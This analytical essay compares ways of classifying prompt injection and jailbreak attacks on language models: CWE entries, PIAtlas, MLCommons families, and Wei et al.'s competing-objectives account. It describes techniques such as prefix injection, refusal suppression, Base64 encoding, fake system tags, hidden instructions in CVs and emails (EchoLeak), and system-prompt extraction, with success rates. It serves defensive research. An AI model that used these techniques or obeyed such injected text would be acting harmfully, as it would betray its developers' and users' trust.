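One advantage of classifying by weakness is that it covers failures that involve no attacker. CWE-1434, for example, covers badly chosen inference settings, such as a temperature that makes a medical chatbot give wrong doses. ATT&CK and ATLAS have no obvious place for this failure because they classify the techniques attackers use.

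The other entries are harder to separate from attacks. In a note to version 4.20, MITRE concedes that it is still hard to tell common attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them. MITRE's *CWE-1426* gives some reasons. Researchers studying a new technology usually start with attacks and their effects, and turn to root causes later. The terminology keeps changing, and there may not be enough well-documented cases to reveal a pattern. MITRE published that entry quickly in July 2024, intending to improve it later, and still discouraged its use as a label in the April 2025 version.

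In the same entry, MITRE describes prompt injection as "an attack that works against many different weaknesses". MITRE lists the term in CWE-1427 only as an alternative name, and warns that it is "attack-oriented" and may involve other weaknesses. It also warns that an indirect injection or a jailbreak may need a different label. It is hard to find one for jailbreaks. CWE-1426 comes closest, since a jailbroken model produces text that breaks the developer's content policy, but it covers only the missing check on the output, not whatever failed in the model's safety training.

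The advice on detection has a similar difficulty. To find out whether a product has CWE-1427, MITRE recommends trying known prompt injection techniques, adapted to the product, and reviewing the design. With SQL injection, a reviewer can read the program and see outside input being pasted into a query. A reviewer can also see outside text being pasted into a prompt, but nearly every useful application of a language model does this. The reviewer mostly has to attack the model to learn whether it will follow the text.

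CWE-1427 is also rarely used. CIRCL's *CWE-1427*, from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed 29 vulnerabilities under it in November 2026, compared with GCVE's 27,427 under SQL injection. Earlier that year there were about 327,000 CVE records in total, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). One of the 29 vulnerabilities let users make the chat assistant in a product called OpsTree REMS ignore its rules and reveal its system prompt.

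The entry is only two years old, and the count is weak evidence of how common prompt injection is. In the April 2025 version of CWE-1426, MITRE itself recommended that labellers use command injection (CWE-77) instead for most prompt injections. CWE 5.0 didn't change this much. MITRE revised the worked examples in CWE-1427 and can now label the stage of AI development, such as training, where a weakness enters, but the definition and the warnings about other labels are the same.

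### What there is to neutralise

The full name of CWE-1427 is "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". Neutralising input means making it harmless to whatever reads it next. This has a precise meaning in SQL, because certain characters, such as the apostrophe, have special roles in its grammar, and a program can mark them as ordinary text.

CWE-1427 is a child of command injection, whose full name refers to "Special Elements used in a Command". MITRE left "special elements" out of the newer entry's name, probably because a prompt injection doesn't need any. David C gives the example of a CV with hidden text telling a recruitment system to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. None of those words is special, since another candidate might truthfully write that she approved budgets or that her last employer ignored her instructions. A filter could block the exact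 phrase, but David C warns against relying on this because an attacker can rephrase it in infinitely many ways.

The entry is inconsistent about this. MITRE writes that a model often has no way to tell which parts of a prompt are malicious, yet it rates removing "intentionally misleading or dangerous characters" as highly effective and marking the difference between the user's text and the developer's as only moderately effective. Removing characters can help against fake markup that imitates the developer's instructions, but an attack written in ordinary English doesn't need dangerous characters.

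MITRE's worked examples, in the version before CWE 5.0, show when neutralisation works. In the first, a chatbot explains the difference between two CWE entries. The user supplies two identifiers, but can also add an instruction to write a poem about parrots in the style of a pirate. MITRE's fix is to reject anything that isn't "CWE-" followed by digits. This works because identifiers have a fixed format, so it wouldn't help Copilot, which has to accept emails.

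In the second example, a joke-telling bot has a secret token in its system prompt, and a user gets it to reveal the token. MITRE first suggests telling the model to refuse such requests, which it says "significantly" reduces the risk. But that instruction goes into the same prompt that the model has already failed to protect. MITRE then suggests leaving secrets out of the prompt, which is much safer because a model can't reveal a token it never received.

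MITRE defends the category in its notes on the AI entries. It argues that the distinction between control and data may matter less than AI researchers think, because CWE mostly defines weaknesses by insecure behaviour. That behaviour may come from code, configuration or what a model learned in training. On this view, even if no grammar separates control from data, prompt injection counts as a weakness because the product behaves insecurely when it treats a stranger's text as an instruction.

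That seems a fair reason to keep prompt injection in CWE, but it isn't enough to make CWE-1427 a good base weakness, because a base weakness is supposed to point to specific methods of prevention. If David C is right that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, the entry describes a property of current language models more than a mistake that some developers make and others avoid.

He proposes treating prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem instead. A confused deputy is a program that has privileges an attacker lacks and can be tricked into using them on the attacker's behalf. Developers can usually repair an ordinary one, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and says developers should therefore limit what a confused model can do. He likes a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing somebody's text should have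 only that person's privileges. Under this rule, a model reading a stranger's email could not open company files.

This rule would have stopped EchoLeak, but it would also have stopped Copilot from answering some legitimate questions, such as whether a supplier's new offer is better than the terms in an internal contract. David C accepts that the remaining risk may sometimes be too high, and in those cases he advises against using a language model for the job.

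### AI systems as software

Limiting privileges is ordinary security advice, and CWE already has an entry for programs that run with more privileges than they need (CWE-250). That entry lists "excessive agency", a common term for AI agents with too much power, as an alternative name. Some security experts think most AI security problems are ordinary software security problems like this one. Lai and Spring wrote in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* (CISA, August 2023) that "AI is a type of software system".

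Their example is a saved model file, which may contain hidden code that runs when a program loads it. This is an old weakness in programs that rebuild stored data. They accept that some problems are specific to AI, such as altered images that hide objects from a security camera, and that these differ in practice from ordinary failures to check input. But they consider such problems "primarily important if the AI-enabled software system is otherwise secure". An attacker can also change a model's output by taking over the server that runs the model.

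CWE's list for AI products reflects this view, since 13 of its 17 weaknesses also occur in software without AI. Examples are path traversal, command injection and missing authorisation. MITRE writes that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from such common weaknesses. Its *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* asks labellers to consider whether a flaw is unique to AI before treating it as such.

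Even some prompt injections exploit ordinary software flaws through the model. One of MITRE's examples is a library that uses a language model to write database queries and chart the results. An attacker could use a prompt injection to make the model write malicious Python code instead of chart code, and the library would run it. MITRE compares cases like this to second-order SQL injection, in which a program stores an attacker's text safely and another part of the program later puts it into a query. The library's developers may never make the model immune to injection, but they can stop the library from running the model's output without restrictions.

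GitLab's experience supports the same conclusion. Its security team found two critical flaws that let attackers run code through its platform for AI agents. Both were in the software around the model, and neither came from prompt injection, according to a talk by GitLab's Julie Davila described in SANS's *SEC536*.

The CVE Program's working group on AI takes a similar position. According to CVE Board minutes, the group believes that most issues arise in applications of AI models and not in the models themselves. It drafted guidance on when an AI flaw should receive a CVE number, whose main subjects include prompt injection and the loading of untrusted model files. It published a blog post on AI vulnerabilities on 18 February 2025 and has worked with CWE's AI group on new and revised entries (CVE Program, 2025).

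NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVE numbers should go to the software that uses a model. A CVE number identifies a product weakness that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. According to NVIDIA, adversarial prompts, poisoned training data and leaks from a model look like vulnerabilities but don't fit that definition.

There is a practical reason to leave failures of the model itself out of CVE records. A CVE record identifies the version of a product that customers need to replace, and a model's tendency to follow injected instructions may be present in every version. But leaving these failures out weakens the evidence that AI flaws are mostly ordinary ones, because CVE records will then mostly contain ordinary flaws however often models fail.

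Lai and Spring's order of priorities has also become harder to apply. It works for an attacker choosing between fooling a model and breaking into its server. In EchoLeak, the attacker had no access to Microsoft's servers and didn't need any, because the model followed instructions sent by email.

### Labelling EchoLeak

Microsoft first labelled EchoLeak as command injection (CWE-77), which MITRE at the time recommended for most prompt injections. The notes for CWE-1427, which might seem the obvious choice, suggest using a different label when the prompt includes third-party material that the application shouldn't have trusted, such as the attacker's email. Microsoft later switched to the broader injection class (CWE-74), against the trend towards specific labels that Summers describes.

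The new label surely covers EchoLeak, which is some kind of injection, but it also covers SQL injection and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. The well-established fixes for those attacks wouldn't have stopped Copilot from following the email's instructions. Someone who looked up the weakness officially assigned to EchoLeak to learn how to prevent similar attacks would mostly find advice about other problems.

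Several labels would be more useful than one. A vulnerability record can carry more than one, and the record for a recent flaw in the open-source tool DeepSeek-Reasonix combines CWE-1427 with an entry for accepting untrusted data along with trusted data. CWE also defines chains, which are sequences of weaknesses that together make a vulnerability exploitable. An unofficial chain for EchoLeak might begin with CWE-1427, for the instructions in the email. The faulty link filter would fit CWE-1426, which covers failures to check a model's output properly. The way a Microsoft service fetched outside addresses on request resembles server-side request forgery (CWE-918), in which a server retrieves an address without making sure the request is going to the expected destination.

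The flaws in the filter and the service have familiar fixes. Developers' most reliable defense against the first weakness in the chain is to restrict what Copilot can read while it processes an outsider's email.

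## The case for sorting by how the attack text is built

Neither ATLAS nor CWE has a category that fits the wording of EchoLeak's email well, although the wording got it past Microsoft's classifier. Damianakis and Psounis think the text of an attack is the right thing to classify. They argue that attackers have comparatively few ways to build text that makes a model obey it, however much the wording varies. Their taxonomy, PIAtlas (October 2026), sorts prompt injections only by how the text is built.

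PIAtlas therefore leaves out the attacker's goal, how the text reaches the model, and whether a person wrote the text or a program found it by trying many variations. The same sentences get the same labels in an email, on a web page or in an agent's stored memory. On this view, many attacks that look new reuse familiar constructions through a new channel.

### Six decisions and six classes

Damianakis and Psounis say they started by asking how a model gets from the text it's given to an action, and where an attacker could interfere, rather than by grouping known attacks. In their running example, the attacker wants an email assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address. The question is then what else in the text the attacker can change while keeping that request fixed.

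PIAtlas treats the model as making six decisions about any instruction it finds. The model has to read the text and work out where it came from, notice the instruction in it, and rank that instruction against the model's existing ones. It also has to decide whether the reasons offered are good enough, whether the request is acceptable in the circumstances, and what form its answer should take. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and PIAtlas has one class for each part.

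| Class | Decision it interferes with | One way to get the meeting notes | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Manipulation | Recognising and ranking the instruction | Say that the new order replaces all earlier ones | 7 |
| Structural Spoofing | Attributing the text to a source | Format the order like a message from the system | 5 |
| Obfuscation | Reading the text | Write the order in a cipher or another language | 8 |
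| Social Engineering | Weighing the reasons to comply | Claim to be the user's manager | 7 |
| Scenario Framing | Judging the request in its situation | Say that the whole exchange is a simulation | 4 |
| Output Coercion | Choosing the form of the response | Dictate the opening words of the reply | 3 |

Each class comes with an explanation of why it works. Structural Spoofing exploits the conversation format that developers train a model to trust. Social Engineering works because the model has learned from human writing how people respond to pressure, and because developers train it to be helpful. Output Coercion exploits the fact that a model writes one token after another. Once the model has written past the point where it would have refused, it tends to continue.

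PIAtlas then divides each class into techniques by a single criterion. It divides Social Engineering by principle of persuasion, so authority claims, emotional appeals and urgency are separate techniques. PIAtlas divides the 34 techniques further into 131 sub-techniques, each a recognisable form of its technique in real text. Invisible characters, for instance, are a sub-technique of character perturbation, a technique in the Obfuscation class. The 34 techniques are much narrower than those in ATT&CK or ATLAS. All of them could occur within ATLAS's single entry for indirect injection.

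### Labelling an attack

The labels apply to spans of text, so most attacks get several. A span is the shortest stretch of text that changes one of the six parts. Damianakis and Psounis compare their scheme to the periodic table, as Bojanova does with her classes of bugs, because each element has one place in the table even though a molecule can combine several elements.

Written rules settle the close cases. A claim of authority in ordinary prose is Social Engineering, but the same claim in a fake system tag is Structural Spoofing. Giving the model a persona is Scenario Framing, while a human pretending to hold some job is Social Engineering. Arguing that the model shouldn't refuse is also Social Engineering, but forbidding it to refuse is Output Coercion. Text in a web page's hidden comments counts as delivery, since the model receives ordinary words, but invisible characters that reach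 the model count as Obfuscation.

Labellers decode any disguised text first, because they need the decoded instruction for the other tests. They check for Instruction Manipulation last and give that label to any plain command that passes no other test.

The taxonomy also has rules for adding and merging classes. A new class must work through a part of the text that no existing class covers, and it can't be a technique of an existing class. It must also appear in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents, and need its own kind of defence. Damianakis and Psounis would merge two classes if models turned out to process both parts of the text in one decision, or if one class could absorb all the other's techniques without changing how they work.

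Several candidates for a new class have already failed these tests. Some attackers escalate gradually over several messages, which PIAtlas treats as Social Engineering that exploits earlier commitments. Others show the model a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies; this is Structural Spoofing. An instruction inside a picture is built the same way as one in an email and differs only in how it is delivered.

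EchoLeak falls under two PIAtlas classes. The email's instructions were addressed to the human recipient and looked like routine steps, both of which are forms of Instruction Manipulation. The email also included a request not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and this pretext is Social Engineering. PIAtlas has a sub-technique for text addressed to the human reader, a detail that ATLAS misses. It doesn't cover the retrieval of the email or the image that carried the data out, which count as delivery.

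That is a large omission for anyone trying to understand the incident, and EchoLeak isn't unusual. Damianakis and Psounis classified 13 disclosed attacks from 2024 to 2026. They assigned each attack to at most three classes, and Instruction Manipulation was always one of them. They concede that in many of these attacks, the trick that mattered was in the delivery.

EchoLeak also fits poorly with the PIAtlas rule that a technique must act on the model, not on a human reader or a detector. The email addressed the employee to get past the classifier, and Copilot might well have followed the same instructions if the email had addressed it directly.

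### How consistent the labels are

To apply PIAtlas on a large scale, Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets into a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions. They labelled 8,663 templates from it, where a template is an attack with its specific request replaced by a placeholder. Of these, 4,663 came from 13 benchmarks and 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant that had live defences. The competition attacks had a rather different mix of classes from the benchmark attacks.

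Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each template by listing every technique present and quoting the words that showed it. The first author then labelled 300 of the templates himself, without seeing the model's labels or which dataset each template came from.

They measured agreement with a score called micro-F1, which combines precision P (the share of the model's labels that the author also gave) and recall R (the share of the author's labels that the model found):

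F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The micro agreement score, calculated by pooling all the labels, was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. Over a third of the model's class labels in this sample were Instruction Manipulation, which is nearly automatic, but agreement on every other class was also at least 0.91.

The scores somewhat overstate how well the model and the author agreed on techniques. The two chose exactly the same set of classes for 87% of the templates, but exactly the same set of techniques for only 56%. Damianakis and Psounis therefore report most of their findings by class and advise caution with any analysis that depends on a single technique.

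A bigger limitation is that the only human labeller helped to write the categories. The result shows that a model can follow the written rules much as someone who helped write them does, but not that two outsiders would agree with each other, which a shared taxonomy needs. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge this and don't claim to have measured agreement between people. They have published every label, quotation and prompt so that others can check the work.

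### The clustering experiment

If attacks really do divide by construction, a program might find that division without seeing the labels. Damianakis and Psounis tested this with an encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. Encoders mostly respond to meaning, so two attacks about bank transfers would usually land close together however they were built. To reduce the influence of topic, the researchers kept the placeholders in the 4,663 benchmark templates and instructed the encoder to represent each text's rhetorical strategy instead. A standard algorithm then sorted the templates into 33 clusters, matching the number of techniques in their labels.

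They compared the clusters with the labels using adjusted mutual information:

AMI = (I − E) / (M − E)

Here I is the information the two groupings share, E is what they would share by chance, and M is the average of the information in each grouping. A score of 0 means the agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means the groupings are identical.

| Grouping compared with the labels | All templates | Without Agent Security Bench |
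|---|---|---|
| Clusters from the steered encoder | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Clusters from the same encoder without steering | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Templates grouped by source benchmark | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The last row is a baseline that sorts templates by source, which recovers some of the labels because each benchmark reuses a few constructions. Damianakis and Psounis predicted that a suitable encoder would beat this baseline, and the steered encoder did. But the margin depends heavily on Agent Security Bench, which supplies 2,000 of the templates, made by combining five wrappers with 400 tool names. Without that benchmark, steering improves the score by only 0.04.

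Comparing pairs of templates on a simpler map with ten clusters gives a more awkward result. Within a benchmark, two templates shared a cluster 98% of the time if they had the same set of techniques and 39% of the time if they didn't. Across benchmarks, pairs with identical techniques shared a cluster only 0.3% of the time, compared with 1.3% for pairs with different techniques. With 33 clusters, both cross-benchmark figures were 0.2%.

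So the encoder separated different constructions within one benchmark's style, but it didn't group examples of the same construction across benchmarks. For instance, plain commands with some added emphasis dominated one cluster of 800 templates from Agent Security Bench and a separate cluster of 738 from two other sources.

Damianakis and Psounis blame the encoder for not finding the labelled groups, since it still responds to vocabulary and grammar as well as construction. They note that two runs of the labelling model agreed almost perfectly, so the labels are stable. They may be right about the encoder, but stable labels are weak evidence that it is at fault, because labels by day of the week would be just as stable and no encoder would find those groups either.

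The original conjecture was that, in the right representation of the text, attacks built the same way form dense regions with gaps between them. The experiment gives this some support within benchmarks and almost none across them. This result matters for the proposed practical use, in which a tester picks a class and explores it by rewording known examples. That use is presented as a suggestion for how to design tests, with no claim to have shown that it finds attacks faster.

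### The search for a seventh class

Damianakis and Psounis also checked PIAtlas against 1,488 categories from 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes. They assigned 779 to at least one of the six classes and judged that the other 709 concern something else, such as the attacker's goal, so no category required a seventh class.

This is useful evidence that PIAtlas has no obvious gap. All 40 persuasion techniques in one earlier scheme, for example, fit into Social Engineering without difficulty. But PIAtlas could hardly have failed this test badly, because its authors decided both where each category belonged and whether it described how attack text is built. They call the result "evidence, not proof" and have published all the placements.

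At least one of PIAtlas's classifications looks forced. PIAtlas puts context overflow, the HackAPrompt trick of padding a prompt to leave little room for the answer, under Obfuscation. But the padding limited the length of the answer rather than hiding the instruction, so Output Coercion seems a better fit.

The number of ways to build an attack depends on the level of detail. PIAtlas could be said to have 6, 34 or 131 kinds of construction. Damianakis and Psounis defend six as a useful level because coarser classes would merge things that attackers change separately. They accept that other counts are possible, and that combining Social Engineering with Scenario Framing would still make sense. *Talk Is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Palo Alto Networks, has 507 categories, drawn mostly from 932 studies. Its taxonomy covers far more than construction,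 including attacks that waste a system's computing power, so its total isn't directly comparable with those of PIAtlas.

### One prompt, one category

A taxonomy of jailbreaks from MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, has the opposite rule about multiple labels. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) put every prompt in exactly one category. Version 0.7, from February 2026, has four families:

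- Perturbation changes the spelling or phrasing of a request but keeps its meaning.
- Encoding Abuse hides a request in a code, unusual characters or a structured format.
- Overt Carriers openly tell the model to drop its rules or adopt a persona.
- Composition & Ordering relies on how the parts of a prompt fit together, such as harmless material around a harmful core.

Maple and colleagues want to report how well a model resists each type of attack. If a prompt fit two types, the benchmark would seem to cover more than it does, and a successful attack would be hard to attribute to either one. They therefore classify each prompt by its dominant mechanism and leave out prompts that combine several mechanisms without a clearly dominant one.

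This is sensible for scoring but leaves out a lot of what attackers do. About 62% of the benchmark templates in PIAtlas belong to more than one class, although those are injections, and nearly all of them have Instruction Manipulation as one of their labels. The MLCommons taxonomy also excludes conversations of several messages, attacks that rely mainly on social engineering, and indirect injection, so it has no category for EchoLeak.

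Maple and colleagues describe an eleven-stage process for building the taxonomy. They drafted a tree of categories, placed attacks from the literature in it, and revised it until every attack had exactly one place. But they had already excluded studies that lacked enough detail to place unambiguously, so the fit is partly due to which studies they included.

MLCommons (2026) says that version 0.7 isn't a benchmark release, and it gives no robustness scores for models. The planned test first gives a model ordinary harmful requests, then jailbreak versions of the same requests, and measures how much its safety grade drops. But the accuracy of the automated judges that decide whether an answer is harmful varied with the type of attack, and an overall accuracy figure hid this. If a judge often misses harmful answers to encoded requests, for example, the model will look better at resisting encoding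 than it is. Maple and colleagues therefore decided that publishing comparisons could mislead people. This is a good argument for having some taxonomy of attacks, because without one nobody would have known where to look for the judges' errors, but it doesn't favour these four families over PIAtlas's six classes.

The PIAtlas and MLCommons taxonomies are both presented as sorting attacks by mechanism, but they divide the same material differently. PIAtlas's Obfuscation includes both misspelling and encoding, which MLCommons puts in separate families. MLCommons's Overt Carriers includes both personas and orders to ignore the rules, which PIAtlas separates.

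### Seven families and 48 students

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, measured how often each kind of attack worked, which neither of these taxonomies had done. They asked 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome to spend two hours each attacking Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The students had nine tasks, such as getting the model to show gender bias or reveal a hidden word. Their attacks succeeded in 185 of 1,364 conversations.

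The researchers then labelled the conversations with seven families of jailbreak, which they also call mechanisms. "Data poisoning" here means manipulating the conversation, not the model's training data.

| Family | What the attacker does | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Introduces false premises or bad examples, or escalates gradually | 198 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | Gives the model a role or an imaginary setting | 696 | 15.1% |
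| Persuasion | Uses argument, emotion or pressure | 250 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | Distracts the model with extra or complicated tasks | 289 | 13.1% |
| Goal conflict | Gives the model aims that compete with its safety rules | 624 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims that the model is in an unrestricted mode | 100 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Disguises the request | 139 | 9.4% |
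| No technique | Asks directly | 110 | 6.4% |

Every family did better than asking directly, but the differences between families are modest and some of the counts are small. Most conversations combined techniques, so one success could count for several families. The tasks also varied in difficulty.

The variation within a family can be much larger. Prefix injection, which often requires the model to begin its answer with a particular phrase, succeeded 31.1% of the time, while the goal conflict family it belongs to had an overall rate of 11.9%. A tester who relied on the family's rate would have badly underestimated this technique, so the family wasn't very projectible, at least for predicting success against this model.

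Giarrusso and colleagues also tested whether their taxonomy helps detect jailbreaks. They gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful attacks and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. GPT-5 detected 65.9% of the attacks without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it. However, because all 91 conversations were attacks, a detector that labelled everything a jailbreak would have scored 100%, and the test couldn't measure whether the taxonomy also caused more false alarms.

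Naming the techniques was much harder. On average, GPT-5 found 22% of the correct families without the taxonomy and 26% with it. The task differed from the labelling in PIAtlas because GPT-5 had to pick out the techniques likely to make the model comply in its next message. The low scores suggest that the high agreement in PIAtlas is partly due to detailed rules and to asking only about what is visible in the text.

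### Are the classes mechanisms?

Damianakis and Psounis call their classes "subversion mechanisms", which implies that attacks in a class share a cause as well as similar text. If they do, a fix that works on one might work on the rest.

They argue that each of the six parts can change while the other five stay the same. That is true of the text, but it doesn't follow that the model makes six separate decisions. An applicant can change the layout of a CV without changing the references, and a recruiter may still form one overall impression. Similarly, a model may treat a claim of authority in prose much as it treats the same claim in a fake system tag, in which case two of the classes would share one mechanism.

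The authors reply that the six decisions are a simplified model of behaviour, not of how the system works inside, and that the classes are a "heuristic approximation". Their rule for merging classes covers this case. Applying it would require measuring models, but the labelling, the clustering and the comparison with earlier schemes all used only text. OpenAI's published rules for its models address five of the six decisions, all except reading the text. This shows that developers find similar distinctions useful for stating what a model should do, but not that the model makes them.

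A different problem is that Instruction Manipulation works partly like an "other" category, which a good taxonomy should avoid. It appears in 99.2% of the benchmark templates, and more than a third of the templates have no other class. Every injection gives an instruction, and a bare command is enough to qualify. Any injection that fits no other class therefore goes into this one, so none can fall outside PIAtlas.

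Damianakis and Psounis would say that a plain command is the simplest kind of construction. It exploits models' training to follow instructions and their weak separation of instructions from other text. Their view is reasonable, because a bare order in a stranger's email is the central case of prompt injection. In practice, though, the scheme looks more like one basic attack with five optional additions than six parallel classes.

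The text of an attack can also be a poor guide to why it works. Some attackers use a program to search for a string of apparently meaningless characters that makes a model comply. PIAtlas usually labels such a string Obfuscation because of how it looks, even though the harmful request may appear beside it in plain language. Damianakis and Psounis explain that one well-known program of this kind searches for strings that force the model to begin its answer by agreeing. That explanation is plausible, but a labeller couldn't work it out from the string, because it depends on how the model responds and what its training taught it to refuse.

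## The case for sorting by what failed in safety training

A fourth way to classify attacks is by what the model did and didn't learn in training. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that the jailbreaks then circulating for ChatGPT worked because safety training fails in two ways, which they named competing objectives and mismatched generalization. The models they tested are long out of date, but researchers still sort attacks by the two failure modes, as in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026).

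### Two failure modes

Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These objectives are usually compatible, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict. In prefix injection, the attacker makes a harmful request and tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. Asking for a particular opening is harmless, so the model's instruction training favours writing it. In the pretraining data, text that begins this way rarely continues with a refusal. In refusal suppression, the attacker forbids apologies, disclaimers and words such as "cannot", so that any normal refusal would violate the user's instructions.

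Mismatched generalization occurs because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. For example, large models learn during pretraining to read Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, but their safety training probably includes few or no harmful requests written that way. A model may therefore understand such a request and answer it. Wei and colleagues also put ciphers, translation into other languages, synonyms for sensitive words and requests for unusual output formats in this category.

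A doorman with photographs of banned guests could fail in both ways. He might let a banned guest in because his employer also told him never to embarrass a customer, or because the guest has grown a beard and no longer matches his photograph.

### The experiment

Wei and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 32 harmful requests adapted from the two companies' own safety testing, so the models' training should have covered them. They tried 30 ways of presenting each request, including sending it unchanged, and read the answers themselves. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave an answer on the topic, whatever its quality.

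| Attack | Failure mode | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request unchanged | None | 3% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | Competing objectives | 22% | 0% |
| Prefix injection with the opening "Hello!" | None (control) | 6% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | Competing objectives | 25% | 16% |
| Refusal suppression with the rules reversed | None (control) | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 | Mismatched generalization | 34% | 38% |
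| Prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64 together | Both | 56% | 66% |
| The same three with added demands on style, content and format | Both | 94% | 81% |
| AIM, a role-play prompt popular online | Mainly competing objectives | 75% | 0% |

The controls are the best evidence for competing objectives. Telling the model to open with a phrase of agreement worked on seven of the 32 requests, while telling it to open with "Hello!" worked on two. If any instruction about the opening could distract the model, both should have worked equally well. The numbers are small, but the difference is in the predicted direction, as it is for refusal suppression.

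For every request, at least one attack worked on GPT-4 and at least one worked on Claude. Wei and colleagues then tried their three best attacks on 317 requests they hadn't looked at while designing the attacks. At least one of the three succeeded on 96% of these requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

Claude's results also show the limits of training against particular attacks. Anthropic had apparently trained the model to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack failed. Claude even refused a harmless request presented as role play. But this training didn't protect it from the other attacks.

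### The prediction about scale

Wei and colleagues predicted that making models larger wouldn't remove either failure. Competing objectives come from what developers reward, which doesn't change with size. Their example was InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose training penalised it for moving too far from its pretrained version while it was learning to be safe.

Wei and colleagues thought mismatched generalization could get worse with scale, because larger models learn more skills that safety training hasn't covered. GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe from harmful requests encoded in Base64 only because it couldn't read them. GPT-4 could read them and answered about a third. The researchers suggested that a future GPT-5 might learn to follow instructions in ROT13, a simple cipher that GPT-4 handled unreliably.

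The prediction has held up fairly well. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) reported that capability benchmark scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), so more capable models were not reliably safer.

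Resistance has improved a lot in some models, though. Davies said that the time needed to find a jailbreak rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months, and attributed such gains to engineering effort. Resistance also varies widely between developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to jailbreak. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000.

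These results are compatible with the prediction, which was only that scale alone wouldn't be enough. They don't show that better safety training closed the gap, because developers now add separate classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs.

Wei and colleagues doubted that such classifiers would work unless they were about as sophisticated as the model. A filter that can't decode Base64, for example, can't recognise a harmful request written in it. But *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2026) reports that nearly every jailbreak tested could be detected by at least one safety filter. Still, a product may not use the filter that catches a given attack, and attackers adapt. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Boundary Point Jailbreaking almost always evaded the classifiers around Anthropic's models, with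 almost no loss in the quality of the answers.

There is also some evidence that mismatched generalization gets worse as models improve. According to *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), attacks using ciphers and less common languages often got past a model's refusals but produced poor answers, probably because the model wasn't fluent in the encoding. A more fluent model would give better answers. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks of various kinds and found that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance when jailbroken, while the more capable Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%.

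### More causes

Other researchers have since added to the two failure modes. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes training as covering regions of possible text. The largest region is everything in pretraining. It contains two smaller, overlapping regions that developers used in safety training, one of helpful responses and one of harmful responses. Competing objectives arise in the overlap, where a response is both helpful and harmful. Mismatched generalization arises outside both smaller regions, in text that safety training didn't cover.

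They add a third failure, lack of robustness, which occurs in parts of the harmful region with too few training examples. There, a small change such as a typo or paraphrase may make the model comply. A fourth category, mixed attacks, covers attacks that exploit more than one failure.

They also divide mismatched generalization into input and output forms. An attacker exploits the output form by interfering with the model's response instead of the request, for instance by writing the first few words of the answer through a programming interface. The distinction is practical because a filter on incoming requests won't stop such an attack, but a company can prevent it by not letting users write any part of the answer.

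In *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, Zhou, Sun and Meng surveyed 43 jailbreak methods from 36 papers. They argue that most earlier surveys describe how attackers manipulate prompts but explain little about why this works, so defenders react to each new method and can't judge which weakness is most serious. Their 2026 taxonomy has four types of weakness, with suggested defences for each.

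| Weakness | What the attacker exploits | One suggested defence |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution | Kinds of text that are rare in the training data | Extend safety training to more languages and subjects |
| Implicit pattern | Human habits the model has learned, such as deferring to authority | Train on examples of role play and claims of authority |
| Attention dilution | The model's limited attention in a long or distracting prompt | Process the input in segments |
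| Prefix dependency | The model's tendency to continue an answer as it began | Check the answer while the model is writing it |

Zhou and colleagues trace the first two weaknesses to training and the last two to how models process and generate text. If they are right, some jailbreaks aren't purely failures of safety training, and more training may not be the best fix.

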